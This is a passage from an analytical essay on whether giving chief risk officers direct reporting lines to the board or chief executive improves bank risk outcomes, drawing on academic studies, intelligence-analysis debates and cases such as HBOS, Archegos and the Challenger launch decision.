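In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) found that independence and influence don't always go together. At a bank she calls Fraser Bank, risk staff measured more and more areas, which helped to establish them as an independent group of experts. At another, which she calls Goethebank, they relied more on experience and on scenarios of what might go wrong, and blurred the line between themselves and the business so that they could influence its decisions. The first approach seemed better for building a separate function, but its practitioners had less to contribute on strategic dangers that nobody could measure.

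Mikes's earlier interviews at fifteen banks help explain why a new title changes so little. She sorted risk functions into four roles. "Compliance champions" mainly kept up with regulation, and "modelling experts" built sophisticated measures of risk. "Strategic advisors" brought judgement to the board's decisions, and "strategic controllers" tied risk measures to how the bank judged performance and committed capital. Both strategic roles took years to develop. The advisors often visited the lower levels of the bank, and the controllers needed political skill as well as good models. Some CROs worried that relying on regulators' authority would weaken their standing with the business.

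None of this research counted warnings. A chief executive's existing support may also make it easier for a risk group to spread its tools, so the tools could be partly a sign of influence. But the organisation chart doesn't easily explain the contrast between Saxon and Anglo.

### Posts created to satisfy outsiders

Some posts may never have been meant to influence decisions. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not they improve the work. Having the expected department keeps an organisation from looking negligent, gives it legitimacy and makes it easier to raise money. Adopting a structure for these reasons is usually called symbolic adoption.

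The expected structure may interfere with the work. Managers then keep the two separate instead of dropping either, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid checking too closely what the new department achieves and assume it is useful. Meyer and Rowan's examples include safety departments and "No Smoking" signs that protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Another example is economists whose analyses let managers show after a failure that they followed prudent procedures, even if nobody read or believed the analyses. A bank can use a CRO in the same way, pointing out after the developers default that it had a senior risk officer with a direct line to the board.

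Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge the output, as in schools. Risk management is similar because nobody can easily count the disasters it prevents. CROs had spread to every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample by 2008, which is at least consistent with the theory. So is Dobbin's (2017) finding that banks' holdings of new derivatives rose sharply after many of them had appointed CROs. But the spread of CROs is also consistent with banks copying a good idea. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to look at what the CROs could do, not just count them.

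### Why access may still be necessary

Supporters of direct lines can accept most of this. Their best reply is that access is necessary, even if not sufficient, because a chief executive cannot act on a warning she never receives. Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the subordinate can pass on what he knows instantly and without difficulty, so it leaves out the problem a direct line is meant to solve. Real banks have that problem. In *Risk Management Failures*, Stulz (2022) lists failure to communicate risks separately from failure to measure them well. Landier and colleagues cite his earlier argument that news of UBS's exposures reached its top management very inefficiently.

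Whether access or receptiveness matters more depends on whether an organisation's warnings mostly fail to reach the chief executive or reach her and aren't acted on. Suppose 34 of every 100 sound warnings reach her and she acts on 30% of those, or about ten. A direct line that carried every warning to her would raise the number acted on to 30. Changing her bonus so that she acts on 60% of the warnings she hears would raise it only to about 20 if the same 34 reached her. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 warnings already reach the chief executive of a bank and she acts on 5% of them. A perfect direct line would raise the number acted on from 4.5 to five, while doubling the share she acts on would raise it to nine.

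The field evidence fits this reply fairly well. About two-thirds of the chief risk officers whom Mikes found to be most involved in strategy reported directly to the chief executive. The rest did not, but they still had access to the top of the organization. That kind of influence therefore seems to require some access to the top, but not a formal reporting line to the chief executive.

The reply to the charge of symbolism is weaker. A chief risk officer appointed for show can still raise warnings if allowed to meet the board alone, an opportunity that one without such access lacks. But the bank can treat those meetings as a formality too.

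### The price of closeness

American intelligence officers have argued since 1949 about how close analysts should be to policymakers. That year Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. According to Davis (1992) in *Analysis and Policy*, Kent wanted analysts to be institutionally independent so that they would stay objective, and to seek guidance from policymakers so that their work would be relevant. But later analysts remembered him chiefly for advocating distance from policymakers. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall reviewed the book in 1949 and rejected its picture of scholars processing information for government planners.

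The fear behind Kent's advice applies even to courageous advisers. Suppose a blunt warning has a 40% chance of changing the chief executive's mind and a softened one has a 20% chance, but bluntness also carries a 30% chance that she stops inviting the CRO. The CRO expects to raise ten more dangers, each with a 20% chance of action. Being blunt adds 0.2 expected successes now but loses 0.3 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.6 later. A CRO who cares only about preventing losses will therefore soften the message, and will probably reason the same way next time.

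The calculation reverses if the risk of exclusion falls below 10%. This strengthens the case for giving the board a say in the CRO's dismissal, and for meetings that the chief executive cannot cancel. It also means that the CRO is most likely to be timid when access depends entirely on the chief executive's goodwill.

An adviser may also soften a warning without deliberate calculation. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes three ways in which relations between leaders and intelligence agencies go wrong. The first is neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts that suit them. This is more likely when the two sides are distant, while the other two problems are more likely when they are close. Under excessive harmony, neither side is willing to challenge the other, and both end up with the same blind spots. Politicization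 is the manipulation of estimates to match what leaders want, either directly through rewards and threats or indirectly through hints.

Those who favour proximity think Kent's followers gave up too much for objectivity. Pherson and Pherson warn that analysts kept apart from policymakers can become too disengaged to provide useful support, partly because they need that contact to know which decisions are coming and when. In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, Brown (2020) asks whether the emphasis on academic objectivity has reduced the influence of intelligence. Kerbel and Olcott observe in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers* that the early worry about closeness to policymakers seems to have come entirely from analysts.

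Richard Betts, the political scientist who wrote *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), thinks analysts should present their findings in ways that engage policymakers' concerns but must never let policy preferences determine those findings. A CRO could follow this rule by opening the note with the effect on next year's profits, without changing the reported number of developers or size of the loans. The rule is harder to apply when a choice affects both presentation and substance, such as whether to call the danger "serious" or "worth monitoring".

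Steinberg, in *The Policymaker's Perspective*, adds that most policymakers do not resist bad news if it is reliable and timely. They get frustrated when they hear only about obstacles, because they also want help finding opportunities. Steinberg is a policymaker and so not impartial about how open-minded policymakers are, but the complaint is believable. It suggests that a chief risk officer who only says no will lose the chief executive's attention.

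Rovner's own evidence suggests that the leader's incentives matter more than the adviser's distance. He compared pairs of cases: President Johnson's treatment of intelligence on Vietnam at two times, the Nixon and Ford administrations on Soviet strategic weapons, and the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Leaders put pressure on intelligence agencies when they had committed themselves to a controversial policy and needed public support for it. They had reason to distort intelligence because the public assumes that agencies with secret sources know best. Explanations based on organisation or individual personalities fit the cases less well. Johnson's administration first ignored the intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it, a change that a fixed distance between analysts and the president could not explain.

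Three pairs of cases are far from enough to show that power and incentives matter more than access. But if they do matter more, a chief risk officer would face the most pressure after the chief executive has promised investors growth in property lending, whatever the officer's place in the reporting line.

Comparing close advisers with distant ones will not show conclusively whether access matters either, because governments may choose the distance in response to the risk of politicization. Lamanna (2011) observes that analysts work more closely with policymakers in Britain than in the United States. He suggests that features of the American system, including less secrecy and a less centralised government, give leaders more reason to politicize intelligence, and that the greater distance is there to limit their opportunity. If he is right, the most distant advisers work where pressure is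 worst, so the comparison will understate the benefit of distance. The same caution applies to AI companies that place safety staff inside the teams building their models.

Supporters of direct lines can also reply that distance from the leader does not protect an adviser from pressure by others. An article in War on the Rocks discusses allegations that analysts at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, were pressed to change their work by senior officials in their own chain of command, not by policymakers. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified intelligence, so the case is only an illustration. Still, the analyst who found the four developers has more to fear from the head of credit risk than from a chief executive she has never met.

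Softening would also have to be severe to cancel the benefit of access. In the bank where 34 of 100 warnings get through and the chief executive acts on 30% of those, a direct line that delivers all 100 in softened form still leads to more action unless she acts on fewer than about 10%. But softening is hard to observe, because a CRO who raises only what the chief executive will accept appears to be heeded every time. Aghion and Tirole note that any measure of influence based on how often a superior overrules her subordinates must allow for proposals they never made because they expected to lose.

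### Four disputed points

The two sides disagree about four things that evidence could, at least in principle, settle.

1. Whether placement goes with outcomes. Supporters of direct lines expect organisations with higher-placed risk staff to do better. Sceptics expect a weak relation, or one that disappears after allowing for how cautious the organisation already was.

2. Whether changing the placement changes the outcomes. If symbolic adoption is common, a company that creates a post or moves it up will go on much as before. If access itself matters, decisions should change after the move.

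3. Whether the key is whom the line avoids. A line that bypasses a superior with a conflict of interest might help even if it goes no higher, while a line to a chief executive with the same conflict might not help at all.

4. Whether frequency adds anything once the line is in place. More meetings could build trust and bring warnings earlier, or they could teach the adviser what the leader prefers not to hear.

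## Whether banks with higher-placed risk officers lost less

The financial crisis of 2007–08 provides a rough test of whether a chief risk officer's (CRO's) position is associated with a bank's losses. American banks entered the crisis with very different risk functions, then faced much the same collapse in house prices and credit. If the CRO's position matters, banks with higher-placed CROs should have lost less.

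### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how 372 American banks organised their risk functions in 2006, mostly by reading annual reports and shareholder documents. They compared this with each bank's share performance from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's share price fell by 38%.

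Having a CRO on the executive board, the bank's top management team, made no detectable difference. About one bank in eight had one, and these banks' shares fell by almost exactly as much as the others'. Having a risk committee made no significant difference either.

Smaller banks did not publish their reporting lines, so this part of the study covers only 85 banks, whose shares fell by 26% on average. Aebi and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the difference associated with each feature of a bank while holding others constant, including its size, capital, loans and earlier share returns. The table gives the results of their main regression. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 or below about -2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

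| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Associated difference in share return | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| CRO reports to the board | +24 points | 2.8 |
| CRO reports to the chief executive | −28 points | −2.0 |
| CRO sits on the executive board | −4 points | −0.6 |
| Bank has a risk committee | −31 points | −2.6 |
| Each meeting of that committee in the year | +5 points | 2.3 |

If a bank's shares fell from $100 to $74, the average for the 85 banks, then by these estimates an otherwise similar bank's shares would have ended at about $98 if its CRO reported to the board and about $46 if its CRO reported to the chief executive. Across five versions of the regression, share returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher with a line to the board and 28 to 37 points lower with a line to the chief executive. Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 combined was also 9.5 points higher with a line to the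 board and 16.6 points lower with a line to the chief executive.

Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants growth may neglect the warnings of a CRO who reports to her. Aebi and colleagues therefore recommend that the two report to the board as equals, though they add that this might reduce a bank's profit in normal years.

If the estimates are right, how high a reporting line goes matters less than whether it bypasses the person with the conflict of interest. A CRO who reports to the chief executive has about as short a route to the top as possible, yet these banks did worse than the comparison group, in which 52 of 72 banks had no CRO on the executive board. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy.

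But reporting to the board doesn't always bypass the chief executive. The chief executive also chaired the board at 76% of the banks with available data.

It is also unclear why these boards would have restrained risk-taking. In the full sample of 372, banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, tended to do worse in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that later turned out badly. They cite Erkens, Hung and Matos, who found lower crisis returns at firms with more independent boards in a sample of 296 financial firms from 30 countries, and Beltratti and Stulz, who found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in an international sample of 98. Neither result concerns the CRO's reporting line, so they don't replicate or refute the main finding,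 but they make it harder to explain, because a board that wanted more risk might not have listened to a CRO who urged caution.

### Thirteen banks

The estimates for reporting lines depend on very few banks. Of the 85 banks, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had a CRO who reported to the chief executive.

In a group of seven banks, a 35-point change in one bank's return moves the average by five points. A change of that size would not be unusual, since the standard deviation of returns across the full sample was about 36 points. In the group of six, one bank losing 95% of its value rather than 35% would lower the average by ten points, more than a third of the estimated effect.

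The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 41 points for reporting to the board, and from almost nothing to 55 points for reporting to the chief executive. The regression also has to separate the effect of the reporting line from many other influences. In their most demanding check, Aebi and colleagues used 24 explanatory variables on 54 banks. They found similar results, but repeating the analysis on the same few banks cannot show whether those banks were typical.

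One reason to doubt the estimate is its size. It implies that having the CRO report to the board would have prevented almost all of a typical bank's loss. A CRO who spoke up in 2006 might have persuaded a bank to sell some mortgages or lend less, but could hardly have protected its shares from a panic that hit the whole industry. It is more likely that the seven banks differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

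Kirschenmann (2011) raised this problem in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft by Aebi and colleagues with the same title. She asked whether banks that take a lot of risk are more or less likely to have good risk governance, and how well the control variables captured risk-taking, since poor controls would bias the estimates. Governance was measured in 2006 and returns afterwards, so losses in 2008 could not have caused a reporting line in 2006, but a cautious board could still have chosen both the reporting line and the safer loans. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had no valid statistical way to correct for it.

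### Committees that rarely met

The result for risk committees rests on slightly more banks, since about 20 of the 85 had one. The 31-point disadvantage in the table is for a hypothetical committee that never met, and each meeting per year reduces it by about five points. A committee therefore had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than a bank with no committee. Committees met about four times a year on average, which implies a disadvantage of about 11 points.

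Aebi and colleagues conclude that having a committee does not help by itself, but having one that meets often does. This would fit the idea that some banks set up committees for show, and also the hedging channel, in which banks with riskier plans set up committees because they expect to need them. However, both effects were significant in only three of the five versions of the analysis.

Kirschenmann objected that the researchers counted banks without a committee as having held zero meetings. The regression therefore mixes whether a bank has a committee with how often existing committees meet. She recommended comparing only banks that had one, but the published version keeps the zeros.

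Vafeas found that boards meet more often when a company is in trouble, but this is less of a problem here than usual. Most banks were still earning good profits in 2006, and any extra meetings at troubled banks would have made frequent meetings look worse.

### An index without the reporting line

Ellul and Yerramilli followed their 72 banking groups for much longer, from the mid-1990s to 2010. They combined six measures into a single index of how strong and independent each group's risk management was:

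- whether the bank had a CRO;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for the year.

The researchers weighted the six measures by principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures most of their shared variation. They therefore did not have to decide which measure matters most, but the weights reflect how the measures move together and not how much each one reduces risk.

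The study tests the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the board's oversight, but none of its six measures covers the CRO's reporting line. An alternative index has a seventh measure called "reports to board", but it records whether a committee of managers, usually the one that oversees the bank's assets and liabilities, reports to the directors or to the chief executive. The study therefore cannot confirm Aebi and colleagues' finding about the CRO's reporting line.

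Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst trading days. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. The results for tail risk and share returns held when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment firms to the sample, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

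Not every bank fit the pattern. Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, against an average of about 0.67, and both survived the crisis in fairly good shape. Citigroup scored 0.48 and needed repeated government rescues. But Wachovia scored 0.83, also above average, and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

Over the full 1995 to 2010 period, the effect was smaller. Tail risk averaged 4.7%, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a fall to roughly 4.4% the following year. Comparing each bank only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of its permanent characteristics, gave a larger reduction, to about 4.1%. These reductions are modest but useful, and more believable than the idea that a reporting line saves a bank about a quarter of its value.

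Comparing each bank with itself over time is the strongest part of the study, because it rules out a settled culture of caution as the explanation. But the result is sensitive to how the index is built. The *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) shows that the estimated effect halves when the index uses the same weights in every year, and is then too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The same happens with the alternative index that includes the managers' committee.

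The appendix also separates the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's committee, which combines the members' experience with how often they met. During the crisis, higher committee quality was associated with fewer bad loans and better share returns, and more weakly with lower tail risk. Higher relative pay was associated only with higher profits. Over the longer period, only pay had a detectable relation with tail risk, and that disappeared when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. These results give a bank little basis for choosing between promoting its CRO and finding better directors.

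Ellul and Yerramilli also ran a test that comes closer to measuring whether banks acted on a warning. They reasoned that a bank with strong risk controls would have spotted the danger in mortgages by 2006, when it could still sell its riskiest mortgage securities fairly easily. Banks that scored higher on the index held fewer of these securities during the crisis. But the very largest banks held disproportionately many, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant. Keys and colleagues (2009), whom Ellul and Yerramilli cite, provide some indirect support. They found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

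### Banks that had already lost money in 1998

Ellul and Yerramilli also looked for signs that a bank's culture determined both its controls and its risks. They used the crisis of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and bank shares fell sharply.

If banks choose strong controls because they plan to take large risks, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have learned from it and strengthened their risk functions more than others did. If a bank's attitude to risk is largely fixed, those same banks should have had weak controls and kept them.

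The evidence favours the view that banks' attitudes to risk stayed fixed. Banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 scored lower on the index over the next eleven years, by about 13% of the average score. Nearly every part of the industry strengthened its risk functions after 1999, but the worst-hit banks did so no faster than other banks. They also showed no extra improvement in 1998–2000, 2000–2003 or 2003–2006, which were checked separately in case an early reaction had faded.

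Aebi and colleagues found similar persistence in share prices, even though the crises of 1998 and 2007–08 had quite different causes. Among the 248 banks in their sample that already existed in 1998, each extra ten percentage points lost in the 1998 crisis went with about 4.5 extra points lost in 2007–08.

This supports the selection effect, since a bold bank would tend to have both a weak CRO and large losses. But the test for learning is weak. Only 37 banks had data for the first period, and the margin of error is so wide that the worst-hit banks could have strengthened their controls twice as much as the others without it showing up in the results. Some other results suggest hedging. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives trading operations had higher scores, as did banks whose chief executives stood to gain more from a volatile share price.

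To get closer to a causal effect, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. They reasoned that a bank tends to follow its peers in strengthening its risk function, but that its peers' decisions should not otherwise affect its losses years later. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk, though the result was statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use.

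Their assumption is questionable because banks of similar size tend to have similar supervisors and may have entered similar new businesses after a 1999 law relaxed the limits on what banks could do. Peers' decisions could therefore reflect conditions that also affected the bank's own risks. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions restrain risk-taking and that changing attitudes to risk also affect both the risk function and risk-taking, but they say the two explanations are very hard to separate. A board alarmed by a bad year, for example, might promote the CRO and cut risky lending in the same month.

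Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the crisis. They are not fully independent, because both cover large American banks in the same crisis. Neither includes data on what happened to any single warning, which requires looking at individual banks.

### HBOS: a warning that reached the board

The British bank HBOS needed government capital in October 2008 and then a takeover by Lloyds TSB. Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk from 2002 to 2005. In a 2009 memo to a parliamentary committee, which Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* reprints, Moore wrote that he had reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis. Aebi and colleagues would have counted him as reporting to neither the board nor the chief executive.

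According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore maintains that he still presented his research to the audit committee and the board, and that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, then personally fired him in November 2004. (Other accounts date the dismissal to 2005.) According to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, Moore had warned that HBOS was "going too fast", with aggressive sales and lending.

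If Moore's account is right, the directors heard his warning but failed to act on it, and the bank kept growing. The warning reached them even though he had the kind of reporting line that supporters of direct access criticise. A study that counted only formal reporting lines would have recorded him as having no direct route to the board, when in practice he had one.

Moore's evidence to Parliament also suggests why his warning failed. He told MPs that Crosby, the chief executive, was the "original architect" of the bank's expansion, The Independent reported. Moore was therefore asking Crosby to abandon his own strategy. A direct reporting line to Crosby would have brought Moore closer to the person with the most reason to reject the warning.

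A reporting line to the board might still have helped Moore keep his job. If HBOS had needed the board's agreement to dismiss him, he might have stayed and repeated the warning as the evidence accumulated over the next four years. But this requirement would have given him little protection if the directors shared Crosby's view.

Much of this rests on the testimony of Moore, who lost his job at HBOS. Crosby says the bank made Moore's post redundant, but Moore rejects this because the regulator required HBOS to keep the post filled. Crosby's former boardroom colleagues and Moore also contradicted each other before MPs. It was also easier to judge whether the bank had grown too fast in 2009 than in 2004, when the directors could have believed in good faith that its pace was safe. But something similar reportedly happened at Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company. Ellul and Yerramilli write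 that David Andrukonis, a risk manager there, tried to alert senior management to the danger of risky home loans but could not restrain them.

### Archegos: a warning that stopped halfway

Credit Suisse had a warning about its client Archegos Capital Management, but it never reached the top of the bank. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos could not pay what it owed. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and used Credit Suisse to make large bets on shares in a few companies with mostly borrowed money.

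Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, describes how the bank's risk grew. A client who bets with borrowed money must deposit margin, money that protects the bank if the bet goes wrong. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's main type of bet from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars when the bet began. If Archegos deposited $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the position doubled in value, the deposit covered only 3.75% of it. The contract let the bank demand more margin when positions grew too large for the market to absorb easily, but the bank never did, apparently for fear of alienating the client.

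Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits. The independent credit risk team had for years listed Archegos's weaknesses, including "poor risk management practices and procedures", but it improved Archegos's credit rating between 2012 and 2016, and in November 2019 recommended more than doubling the limit on the bank's potential exposure. The lawyers found no fraud and no missing controls, and found that some employees raised concerns appropriately. The bank's systems had identified the risks, but staff in both the business and the risk function failed to deal with them.

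A reporting line can fail far below the CRO, as one appointment shows. The business that served Archegos had its own risk unit, which set margins and worked alongside the traders. When the unit's head died in February 2020, the bank replaced him with a manager who had covered Archegos for several years in sales and marketing. As head of the unit, he was supposed to control the risk from Archegos, but he also became the main contact for the client.

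The concerns reached a committee that oversaw the bank's exposure to clients. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and March 2021, but the bank did not reduce its exposure after either meeting, and nobody escalated the matter further. Senior management did not know the size of the exposure until Archegos collapsed, according to *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (Hetzner, 2021). Days before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

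People with the power to demand more margin heard about the danger and did too little, and nobody then took the warning to someone who might have overruled them. It was also unclear who should have acted. According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster*, the business had two co-heads, and each believed the other was running it.

The directors who commissioned the inquiry had an interest in a finding that the news never reached the top. But the lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other data, and their account is unflattering to the bank.

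A better reporting line between Credit Suisse's CRO and its board would have done little to help a warning that had stalled several levels below the CRO. A rule that any breach of a risk limit is automatically escalated after, say, ten days would have been more useful, because it would not have depended on an employee's willingness to annoy the bankers who served a profitable client. The same rule would have changed nothing at HBOS, where the directors had already heard the warning.

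## What happened when risk posts were created or moved

Banks with strong risk functions may have lost less in the crisis because they were cautious to begin with. One way to address this problem is to compare what organisations did before and after they created, moved or lost a risk post. Changes that outsiders imposed are the most useful, because the organisation's own attitude to risk cannot explain them.

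### A law that forced banks to appoint risk officers

Besides setting the rule on CROs at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, treated this as a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts banks into groups roughly as a researcher might. They followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

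Many large banks already had what the law required when Congress passed it. Of the 52 banks that were above the $10 billion threshold throughout, 38 had a risk committee. Of the 23 above the $50 billion threshold, 19 had a CRO. Only the 14 banks without a committee and the four without a CRO had to change.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much risk changed at the banks that had to appoint someone, then subtracted the change at the banks that already had someone. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis or the new stress tests in the same law. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the crisis fell in the "before" years and nearly every bank looked safer once it was over.

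Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns over a year. These are the averages for the CRO requirement:

| | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 banks that already had a CRO | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |
| Four banks that had to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |

Risk fell by about half in both groups. It fell 0.3 percentage points less at the banks that had to appoint a CRO, a difference that could easily be chance. But once the researchers allowed for differences in size, profits, lending and other features, the gap grew to 0.4 percentage points and became statistically significant. That is about 23% of the sample's median volatility of 1.7%. On this estimate, banks forced to appoint a CRO ended up with more risk than they would otherwise have had.

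Under the same method, requiring banks to create a risk committee had no detectable effect on volatility. After the same adjustments, the 14 banks that had to create one differed from the other 38 by about 0.1 points.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also tried regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one had to have a risk committee, so a sudden drop in risk at $10 billion would suggest that committees reduce risk. They found no such drop. But they had to include banks with assets from $3 billion to $17 billion to get even 69 yearly observations, and banks that different in size are not very alike. They found only three usable banks near the $50 billion line, so they could not test CROs this way.

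A later version of the study extended the data to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers ran 120 variants of the analysis. In 83% of them, the forced change had no significant effect on risk. Risk was significantly higher in 14% and significantly lower in 3%.

### How much four banks can show

The four banks with new CROs were less volatile than the others both before and after the law, but their volatility fell by less. This doesn't show that the new CROs made their banks dangerous. The banks that already had CROs suffered larger swings during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall. With 2008 and 2009 left out, the estimated effect became a reduction of 0.1 points, which was not significant.

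Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. They moved in parallel before the crisis but not during it, so the alarming estimate depends on the two years when that assumption is least believable.

Four banks are also too few for much confidence in either direction, and standard methods tend to understate the margin of error when so few organisations change. The 14 banks without committees provide a somewhat better test, though it could still have missed a modest benefit.

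The committees did look beneficial on one measure, the estimated probability that a bank would default within a year. This probability averaged 0.6%, and it fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to create a committee meeting the law's main requirements. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappears when the crisis years are excluded, but their estimates for the remaining years are about as large. The benefit did disappear in the regression discontinuity test.

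A more basic limitation is that the researchers could not see what the new CROs were able to do. The rules required CROs to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but company filings did not show whether they did. The researchers counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive's title contained the word "risk". (Ellul and Yerramilli also counted some chief credit and compliance officers, which helps explain why every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008.) Because the study measured only whether a bank had a CRO, it can't show whether the reporting line mattered.

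Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have filled the posts without giving them power. The word "risk" appeared 170 times in the average bank's documents for shareholders in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the count rose no faster at the banks that had to change. Alternatively, closer attention may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, so that the effects cancelled out.

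Drexel University's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) offers a third explanation, that the banks with most to gain from a CRO or a risk committee already had one. If so, the law's effect was measured at the banks least likely to benefit. The result would still be evidence against requiring a CRO or risk committee at every bank, but only weak evidence about whether one would help a bank that wants it.

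### More derivatives after the CRO arrived

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied an earlier wave of appointments, which banks made partly to show regulators that they took risk seriously. They examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

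Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds of derivatives, including swaps and credit derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. At JPMorgan, the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when the bank promoted a CRO, and 2008. The whole market for credit derivatives also grew enormously in those years, and JPMorgan merged with another large bank, Bank One, in 2004, which makes the increase less striking.

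Pernell and colleagues give two explanations, one of which concerns the CROs' goals. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when disaster seemed remote. They responded by presenting themselves as able to raise profits, and adopted the goal of maximising risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. Suppose a bank can afford to lose $100 million in a bad year, but would lose only $60 million with its current business. A CRO who wants to prevent disaster would see the other $40 million as a safety margin, while one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns would see it as wasted capacity. Newswise describes CROs using derivatives to bring risk up to the edge of what was allowed.

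The other explanation is moral licensing, psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave less carefully after doing something virtuous. Pernell and colleagues suggest that an organisation can do the same, and that trading-desk managers felt less need to police themselves once their bank had appointed a senior executive to look after risk.

If this is right, a better-placed CRO could change the number of warnings as well as what happens to them. In the bank with the four property developers, the head of property lending might have worried about the developers himself before the CRO arrived. Now he assumes that somebody else is checking. The CRO's warnings reach the chief executive more easily, but the bank has lost someone who used to notice problems before anyone had to warn about them.

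The main objection is again the selection effect. A bank that plans to expand into complicated derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, and companies with more debt and less stable cash flows are more likely to appoint one. CROs were associated with new derivatives and not old ones, but a bank expanding into new markets would show the same pattern even if its CRO had no effect.

In the Dodd-Frank study, derivatives trading did not rise significantly more at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO than at the other 19. This does not reproduce Pernell and colleagues' result, but four banks are too few to refute it, particularly as banks had become warier of derivatives by then.

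Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing money on them, since a bank can use a swap to reduce its risk. Pernell herself points to Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis but got into much less trouble. Perhaps Canadian CROs had different aims, or their chief executives and investors kept them in check. Either explanation would mean that the effect of the post depends on its holder's aims, which aren't shown on an organisation chart.

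### NASA's new safety office

NASA, the American space agency, provides a longer before-and-after comparison, in which investigators traced individual warnings. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because they feared that the boosters' rubber seals would fail in the cold. NASA managers who oversaw the boosters challenged the advice in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The senior officials who approved the launch never learned that the engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

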